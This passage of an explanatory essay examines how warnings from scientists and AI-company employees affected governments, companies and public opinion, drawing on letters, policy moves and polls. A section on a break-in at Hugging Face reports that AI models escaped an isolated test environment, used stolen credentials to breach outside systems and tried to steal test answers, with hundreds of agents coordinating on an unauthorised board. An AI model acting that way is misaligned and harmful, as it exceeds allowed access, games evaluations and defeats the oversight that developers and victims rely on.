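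No government appears to have answered the letter directly. Two events in the news that week came before the letter, though they look like replies to it. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters on 9 October that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems, and the US government lifted its block on British testing two days later.

Canada has come closest to what the signatories want. Riehl suggested that their solution "may already be in the works", because the country's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had proposed a "technology stability board" to oversee the testing and release of models and collect incident reports. But Solomon was already discussing the board with other G7 governments on 22 September, three weeks before the letter, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Carney had suggested the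 idea the previous week, modelling it on the Financial Stability Board, through which national regulators coordinate rules for banks and markets. That body cannot force any country to comply, so a similar board for AI would give the scientists a place to report incidents but little enforcement.

Earlier warnings may well have influenced Carney. The Canadian Press mentions the "global alarm" of those weeks, and the two best-known signatories both live in Canada. Company executives had also spoken to him, as they had to Sunak. At a private G7 lunch in June, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reports that Canada was in favour. The lunch produced no binding result.

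Canada has kept pushing since the letter. Carney met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on 17 November and reportedly proposed that countries share lessons from AI incidents. They agreed to strengthen cooperation, but the Canadian summary of the meeting contained no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). On 3 December, Solomon was still telling reporters that somebody needed to set up a board very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

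Scientists had also made the main request before. In September 2024 a smaller group asked for national AI authorities and, in the long run, an international body (Fortune, 2024). Governments largely ignored them. Two years later, after AI agents had broken into several companies, a prime minister was promoting a similar body to other heads of government. The break-ins seem to have prompted this interest after repeated letters had failed to, although the earlier letters meant that officials who suddenly wanted a proposal could find one ready.

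### The International AI Safety Report

Sunak's speech also led to a different way for scientists to inform governments. He proposed an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the governments at Bletchley asked Bengio to chair a report on the state of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts contribute to each full edition, and about 30 countries, the EU and the UN have nominated people to an advisory panel.

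The report differs from an open letter mainly in how it treats disagreement. People who dislike a letter don't sign it, so a letter always looks unanimous, whereas the report has to describe the disagreement. The 2025 edition records that some experts think loss of control is implausible, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Officials will learn more about the field from this than from a list of signatures. The report also makes no policy recommendations, so a government can easily accept all of it without committing itself to anything, and can just as easily ignore it.

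Unlike the climate panel, the writers do not need governments to approve their summary line by line. This makes them faster and more independent, but governments may feel less bound by a text they have not negotiated. A yearly report is also slow for AI. The second full edition came out five months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the writers now publish shorter updates between editions.

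Bengio chairs the report and has also signed most of the letters, which gives critics an obvious reason to doubt the report's neutrality. The rule against recommendations helps, as does having a large group of contributors who can object. It would help more if he signed fewer letters, though governments may know him partly because he is a prominent campaigner.

The report is easier to connect with legal texts than the letters are. The Californian working group cited it. Bengio and the report's lead writer, Daniel Privitera, also helped lead the drafting of safety rules in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to follow in 2025. These were appointments of the kind Haas described. The EU had decided to have a code before the report's first full edition appeared, so here too the experts influenced how a government carried out a decision it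 had already made.

The October signatories asked for a public register of containment failures, which would also improve the report. The report's writers can assess only the incidents they know about, and Duvenaud said in September that OpenAI had not disclosed all of its incidents.

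## Do warnings from AI company staff carry more weight, or less?

The people who know most about unreleased AI systems work for the companies that build them. They may use a model for months before the public hears of it, and they see failures that nobody publishes. But their income depends on these companies, so listeners may suspect them of exaggerating the danger to make the product sound powerful, or of playing it down to protect the business.

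The physicians who warned about nuclear war had neither this knowledge nor this conflict of interest. They did not make bombs, and nobody suspected that their warnings were marketing. Company researchers have more in common with the physicists who built the atomic bomb, who knew far more than the public did but whose employer controlled who heard from them. In July 1945 about 70 scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed Leo Szilard's petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated terms of surrender. They sent it through official channels, and Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

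### The break-in at Hugging Face

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment in July 2026 during a test of how well they could hack. The models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems and steal the answers to the test.

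METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own tests. So people inside an AI company do not always know what its models are doing. Insiders had the advantage afterwards, because OpenAI held the records of what the agents had done, and METR could hardly have counted the agents without those records.

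OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Axios reported that Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training. According to Nolan, several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the risk level that OpenAI calls "critical", at which it had promised to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI did not confirm this.

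### What the employees asked for

A week later, on 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

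This is a request for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. The Wall Street Journal overstated what people had signed when it described the statement in September as an endorsement of a coordinated slowdown.

Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that the list had 1,171 names in one early version and 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, several of Anthropic's founders and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Andrew Trask counted the names on the first evening and compared them with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. The blogger thezvi reproduces his figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

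| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

The employee totals presumably include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, so the share of researchers who signed must be higher. Some employees may also have agreed without signing. But given the table, no one can claim that most of the staff at these companies endorsed the statement. Half of the names came from one company, and thezvi noticed that Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing.

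Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. OpenAI wrote that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. Because a chief executive signed the statement and another company helped with the text, it is not really a protest by workers against management. Employees could sign with little fear for their jobs, so a signature shows less courage than it would have if the companies had objected. But the companies' support made the statement more useful to officials, who could quote the companies' own words if the companies later opposed the tools it asked for.

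The statement's wording is vague enough for people with quite different views to sign it. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, welcomed the statement but said it was far from candid. He pointed to the phrase "emerging risks", which a reader could take to mean hacking incidents and a signatory could take to mean extinction. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes it might bring. Thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile, because plainer language would have lost many signatures. Both are probably right, so the signatures are good evidence that insiders expect automated research to be dangerous,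 but poor evidence of how dangerous each of them thinks it is.

### Washington's response

The Trump administration was already intervening in AI before the statement appeared. Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan describes these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. The signatories were therefore addressing a government that was willing to hold back a model but had no settled procedure for this.

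On 3 August the administration finished a voluntary framework under which companies would let the government preview powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. An earlier executive order had called for the framework, so it can't be credited to the employees. On 7 August, Trump said in an interview that Congress wanted to regulate the industry "out of business", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump Says Congress Wants to Regulate AI Industry ‘Out of Business’* (2026).

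Trump's resistance hardened in September, when the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown. On the 13th he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes him writing that week of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a more serious reason for refusing to pause: China would not, and if it pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". The signatories had anticipated this objection, so they asked for an international effort. Bessent was treating Chinese behaviour as fixed, while the signatories wanted the government to find out whether an agreement that both sides could check could change it.

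Congress did no better. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord in which the companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, which promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The force has since told developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in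 *The strongest AI bills yet*.

The accord goes further than Trump seemed willing to go in August, but the employees did not ask for outside auditors in July. It looks more like the promise to admit independent evaluators that Amodei made in an essay on 12 September and Altman matched the same day. Two of the six companies had therefore already offered what the government adopted, which made it easy to adopt. More disclosures of agents breaking into outside systems, including government websites, also came out during September and probably made it harder for the government to do nothing.

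The closest match to the July request is an incident-reporting hotline between the United States and China. Amodei mentions it in a second essay, published on 30 November, and credits the White House with taking steps to establish it. A hotline would help the two governments tell an accident from an attack, but it would not let either one check how fast the other is automating AI research. No public information connects the hotline to the employees' statement.

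Congress may go further in 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and three bills now propose a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. If one of them passes, anyone assessing the employees' influence will have to separate it from that of the break-ins, the election and the other warnings of 2026. The drafters' notes on who persuaded them would help, if they kept any.

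### What changed inside the companies

The clearest documented sign of the statement's effect is in Anthropic's own plans. Around the start of September, the company announced temporary changes to its pace of development. It explained that senior leaders and many employees had signed a letter on pacing, and said it would "say more in the coming weeks" about how it would help (Fortune, 2026). Amodei's first essay followed within two weeks. Since Amodei had also signed the letter, it is hard to say whether the employees had persuaded the company or the company was citing its own view. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the changes were a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading companies.

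OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and said three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Recent incidents explain these decisions better than a July statement does. The restraint was temporary, since OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November.

In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's reasons, which were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers needed to copy it). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American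 companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much the delay would slow down dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median of two to three days and says this is probably a slight underestimate. A six-week delay can slow these capabilities by only a few days because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can still run smaller experiments and use existing models to write code, so the next model should start late but with a better design.

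Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Lifland estimates that this would do more than a six-week delay, because the wait recurs with every new model and interrupts the process by which each one helps build the next. By the same estimate, keeping up the wait while AI research became automated would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

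These figures come from a model of events that have not happened, and the group that built it wants a much longer pause. Delaying capabilities was also not the main purpose of the six weeks. If Anthropic uses them to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay may be worth more than the estimate of two or three days suggests. Still, Lifland's estimate usefully corrects the idea that delaying one training run by six weeks delays AI progress by six weeks.

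### Marketing and regulatory capture

Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies called the companies' warnings overblown or self-serving. Critics on the other side of politics are suspicious too. A company that says its product could escape human control is also saying that the product is extremely capable, which may appeal to investors and customers. Critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. An AI company might ask for safety rules that only the largest developers could afford to follow, or for a weak national law that overrides stricter state laws.

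The best evidence of an attempt at capture is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to a few congressional offices in October. According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), registered outside evaluators would have assessed frontier models and reported imminent risks within 72 hours. But the Commerce Department would have had to ask a court before blocking a model, and could do so only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would have overridden some state laws, including California's SB 53.

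A month earlier, Amodei had publicly called for the industry to slow down. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a campaign group, said the bill could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than under existing law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would change the language on state laws and reconsider the thresholds. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that by 30 November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". The company deserves some credit for changing its position, but it did so after a journalist obtained a confidential draft. Without the leak, the weaker version might have advanced much further.

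Alex Bores, a New York legislator who helped write his state's AI law, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he cites OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, such as a policy for reporting serious incidents, but that does not explain why it opposed an audit requirement.

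Companies' views of safety also fit their commercial interests fairly well in the dispute about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Four days before the employees published their statement, Microsoft and many other companies published a letter defending these models and distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. OpenAI later signed it. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, refused to sign and asked for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, though it said it had never supported banning open weights.

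One reply is that this evidence concerns companies, while the July statement came from individuals. A researcher at Google has no say in how OpenAI lobbies. This is a fair defence of most signatories, but a weaker one for the executives among them. Another is that people with no shares in these companies, including academics, give similar warnings. A financial motive cannot explain why these academics agree, though it might explain why a company pays to have their views heard.

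Defenders also point out that the warnings have downsides for the companies. In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies can be sued for misleading investors, so this statement carries more weight than ordinary advertising. But it is not very strong evidence of sincerity, since lawyers tell companies to list every conceivable risk in such documents so that investors cannot complain later. The warnings would also have been a poor way to win over this administration. Anthropic said in the same filing that it expected disproportionate scrutiny from the government, and the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI that month about their security incidents.

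One test of a company's warning is whether the company would lose anything if governments followed its advice. A company that delays its own training while rivals continue will probably fall somewhat behind, so Anthropic's six-week delay is fairly good evidence that it means what it says, even if the effect on AI progress is tiny. But if a slowdown bound every company, the leaders could spend less on training and keep their customers, since no rival would have anything much better to sell. A company that supports such a slowdown therefore gives up less than it might seem. It would give better evidence by supporting a law that lets officials stop its own models, and then not lobbying to weaken it.

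### The price of speaking out

Employees who criticise their company take more risk than those who sign a statement it has endorsed. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause, and OpenAI released former employees from it.

That June, thirteen people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reported their complaint that AI companies had retaliated against people who spoke out. Several signed anonymously, which gives that complaint some support. The signatories asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, tolerate open criticism,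 and create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who went public after that channel had failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and most of what worried them was legal. An engineer who finds her company dumping chemicals can report a crime, but no law forbids a company from training a model that its own researchers don't know how to control.

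California's SB 53 partly closed this gap in 2025. It protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. But it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone with suitable authority inside the company. A researcher who trains models and posts a warning on social media would probably meet neither condition.

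In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that they were "gambling with our lives". His warning is hard to call marketing, since he named his employer and gave up his job. Few industries have senior safety staff who would support such a warning under their own names, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He added that although the company was trying its best, it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

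Trump's adviser David Sacks and others in Silicon Valley said that Coxon had coordinated with non-profits hostile to the industry. Coxon said he had acted on his own (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). Critics made a similar accusation against physicians who worked with Soviet colleagues. The accusation against Coxon has the same weakness, because help with publicity would not make him wrong about how the companies behave.

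Amodei published his call for a slowdown four days after Coxon resigned, but Anthropic had already said that it would soon announce more about pacing, so the resignation may not have prompted the call. Coxon may have affected its timing or tone, and he certainly enlarged its audience.

Warnings that stay inside a company are harder to assess. According to a New York Times report of 29 September, some OpenAI employees had told executives that the company was supervising its model tests poorly, and the executives dismissed the concern to avoid delaying releases. If the report is accurate, employees with the relevant knowledge warned the right people before the public heard anything, and it made little difference.

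Ten days later, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

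Nobody outside the company can judge whether the dismissals were justified without seeing what the researchers shared. A company that stores valuable and dangerous models needs rules about information, and safety staff can break them. But the researchers' colleagues cannot see the evidence either, and some will conclude it is safer to say less to outside evaluators. The researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. SB 53 might not have helped them, because it does not list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients of protected disclosures.

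### When a joint slowdown looks like a cartel

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had illegally coordinated when they supported a slowdown, which is in effect a legal version of the capture charge. In antitrust law, an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly looks much like an agreement to raise prices, because customers pay the same and get less.

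American courts generally protect competitors who jointly petition the government, even for a law that would help them against their rivals. The employees who signed in July were petitioning the government, so they were probably protected. Executives who publicly promise to match each other's restraint have less protection because they may be making an agreement with competitors, although a public statement of support is not necessarily an agreement.

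Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to issue guidance. That seems sensible, because an exemption written for safety talks could also protect discussions of prices and release dates. Until regulators issue guidance, a company lawyer has a legitimate reason to advise an executive not to coordinate, whether or not the executive wants to.

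### Refusing to work

Employees can also withhold their labour, the source of influence that Belfield added to Haas's theory. In February 2026, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" after Anthropic refused demands from the Pentagon. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, they urged their own leaders to refuse to let the companies' models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight.

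The letter was a way to share information. Officials could pressure each company by suggesting that its rivals were about to give in, but the signatories wrote that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works elsewhere, gave a similar reason for signing in July. He wanted to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate.

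The results in February were mixed. Within days OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said it preserved both limits, but critics doubted that the wording was strong enough. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Google had lost one contract because of the 2018 protest over Project Maven. This time the Pentagon was ready to punish a company that refused, and a rival was ready to replace it, so employees had much less power over the outcome.

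An engineer who walks out alone loses her salary and changes almost nothing, but if a thousand walk out together, the company may have to stop training its next model. One proposed solution is a conditional walkout. In its simplest form, each employee promises to stop work if a certain event occurs and enough colleagues have made the same promise, so no one has to go first. A trusted third party could keep the names secret until enough employees had signed up.

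OpenAI's staff have shown that such a threat can work. In November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless it reinstated him. He was back within days. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. Microsoft had offered them jobs, nearly everyone agreed, and they had a financial interest in his return because a sale of employee shares was pending. Employees who walked out to slow down AI would be acting against their financial interest as shareholders.

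Recruiting enough employees would also be hard. Half of those in Trask's count would be about 13,000 people, twelve times as many as signed a statement that required no sacrifice. A walkout would need fewer than half, because a few hundred specialists may be enough to halt a training run. But specialists at every leading company would have to walk out at about the same time, or the walkout would mainly help whichever company kept its staff. The trigger would have to be something employees could verify, such as a breach of a published safety rule, rather than a general feeling that things had gone too far. American labour law also protects people who strike over pay and conditions much more clearly than people who strike over what their employer makes.

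This bargaining power may not last. In September Anthropic said that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development work. As that share grows, a company could lose more of its researchers and still keep going. Thezvi likewise urges employees to organise before they lose their leverage. Employees who want to be able to slow down automated research will have to use their influence before much of that research is automated.

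### Outside experts judge Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by the 24th. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the physicist Max Tegmark and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

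Unlike the July signatories, most of them could criticise Anthropic without risking their jobs, but they could not inspect its unreleased models or its security. They did not need that access to make their main accusation, that Anthropic's conduct did not match its warnings, because anyone can compare a company's statements with its public actions. It is harder to judge from outside whether Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors. The group could agree on the accusation, but it ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so its members cannot have agreed on how dangerous AI is. Pinker, for example, has long argued that fears of AI destroying humanity are misguided.

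Amodei's defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is that a careful company at the front can lead the others to adopt better practices. He says that applicants who choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become interested in it. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. His critics could reply that only the company can measure whether the good effect outweighs the bad one, and that it has a strong incentive to conclude that it does.

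Amodei announced the training delay twelve days after the statement. The delay had begun in November, but he did not say when the company decided on it, so the critics may have influenced the decision, only the announcement, or neither. Anthropic did slow down without waiting for its rivals, which addresses part of the critics' complaint. But the delay does not restore the commitments the company dropped in February, because it was voluntary and Anthropic could choose not to repeat it.

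Anthropic has also begun working with independent evaluators inside the company, who could learn what the July signatories know without owning its shares. How independent they are depends on who pays them, whether they can publish findings the company dislikes, and whether it can remove them for doing so.

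## Have the warnings changed what the public believes about AI?

Pollsters have measured agreement with the warnings many times since 2023, but there is much less evidence about what caused it, and nearly all of that evidence comes from the United States. A poll in which most Americans say they fear AI doesn't show that researchers' statements frightened them, because people can agree with a warning they have never heard. It also doesn't show that the fear will affect how they vote.

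### Do people agree with the researchers?

Three days after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, the research group Rethink Priorities (2023) began an online poll that showed the statement to American adults. It polled 2,503 people on 2 and 3 June, analysed the answers of the 2,407 who passed its attention checks, and adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated that 59 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26 percent disagreed.

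Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 15 percent. That was three times what AI researchers gave for an extremely bad outcome that autumn, though the two questions differed. The most common answer was about 1 percent. In an earlier survey that offered verbal answers instead of asking for a number, 66 percent called extinction "not at all likely". Many people probably had no settled view and worked one out when the pollster asked.

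In a follow-up survey, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, people who rejected the sentence explained why. Thirty-six percent said other problems mattered more, 23 percent didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 22 percent thought it wasn't a threat yet. Many objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which had helped make the sentence quotable. One respondent wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Another pointed out that Siri still couldn't reliably transcribe a text message. That objection was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now that AI agents have broken into companies.

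By autumn 2026, concern about AI was widespread. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the speed was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

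*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with different questions about AI. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, though many people chose a middle option when the survey offered one. In the Quinnipiac University survey, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good and 34 percent expected the reverse. In an Ipsos survey, 17 percent called AI extremely bad for society and 2 percent called it extremely good.

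Roser used only surveys that recruited people at random. Anyone can join an opt-in online panel, and some people on these panels answer carelessly or dishonestly. In one opt-in poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew Research Center asked a random sample, 3 percent agreed. Rethink Priorities drew its respondents from an opt-in panel. Its adjustments and attention checks help, but small differences between its figures and those of a telephone poll are weak evidence of a real difference in opinion.

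Roser also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". He reasonably takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk, but a person can be somewhat concerned about something she thinks has a 1 percent chance of happening. When The Argument, an American magazine, asked voters a few months earlier whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct, 27 percent said yes. The difference in wording probably explains most of the gap.

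Most Americans agree with the general warning that AI is dangerous and moving too fast. There is less evidence that they support any particular remedy. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. But the institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023, and the phrase "until safety is proven" makes a pause sound as if it has no downsides.

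### What repeated questions show

If the warnings changed many minds, concern should have risen after the major statements. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans six times how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
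| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, and both the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared in that period. But ChatGPT had come out less than three weeks before the December survey, so most Americans first heard of it or tried it in those same months. The pause letter was a reaction to GPT-4. The same new products alarmed both the researchers and the public, and concern could have risen just as much if nobody had signed either document.

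Concern then stayed level for three years, through the 2025 calls for red lines and for a ban on superintelligence. Those statements either had little effect on this measure or mostly reached people who were already concerned.

YouGov's polling on extinction itself is less encouraging for the signatories. In April 2023, after the pause letter but before the extinction statement, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, a total of 46 percent. In November, six months after the statement, YouGov (2023) found 43 percent. The figure had fallen to 36 percent by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs, but YouGov (2025) later reported that it was rising again. If the extinction statement raised concern about extinction, the increase was too small or too brief to show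 up in these polls.

Rethink Priorities came closest to a before-and-after test of the statement. In mid-April 2023 and again in early June, it asked people how much they worried about AI in daily life. The share who worried a fair amount rose from 21 to 24 percent, and the share who did not worry at all fell from 27 to 24 percent. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52 percent chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent. The chance would be 50 percent if worry had not changed, and the researchers could not rule out that there was no change. The statement may also have needed more than three days to reach people who don't follow the news closely.

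The events of 2026 are just as hard to separate. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent held this view in February. AP-NORC's figure was 64 percent in October, after the break-in at Hugging Face, the employees' statement and the calls by company heads for a slowdown. The near-identical figures suggest that none of these events had much effect on this opinion. However, 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, and Pew's figure might have been higher if they had been pressed to choose.

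The public's feelings about AI may have changed more than its opinions. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. The break-in happened during that period, but other events over those nearly two years could also have contributed to the rise.

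Experience with jobs and schools is also an important influence on what the public believes about AI. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54 to 64 percent in the year to March 2026. Scientists have said little about schools in their best-known statements, so that increase very likely came from people's own experience and from other news.

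Young adults' attitudes also suggest that much of the discontent has causes other than the warnings. Pew found that most of the rise in concern among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years, while concern among younger adults was still climbing in 2026. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey early that year, 53 percent of adults under 30 were negative about AI, compared with 32 percent of those aged 65 and over. Yet in 2023 Rethink Priorities had estimated that the youngest adults were the most likely to disagree with the extinction statement. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that they were also the most pessimistic about jobs, which could turn them against AI without any warning from researchers.

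### Experiments with warnings

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who reads a warning. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people, all but 1,500 of them American. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI threatening humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, others read about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

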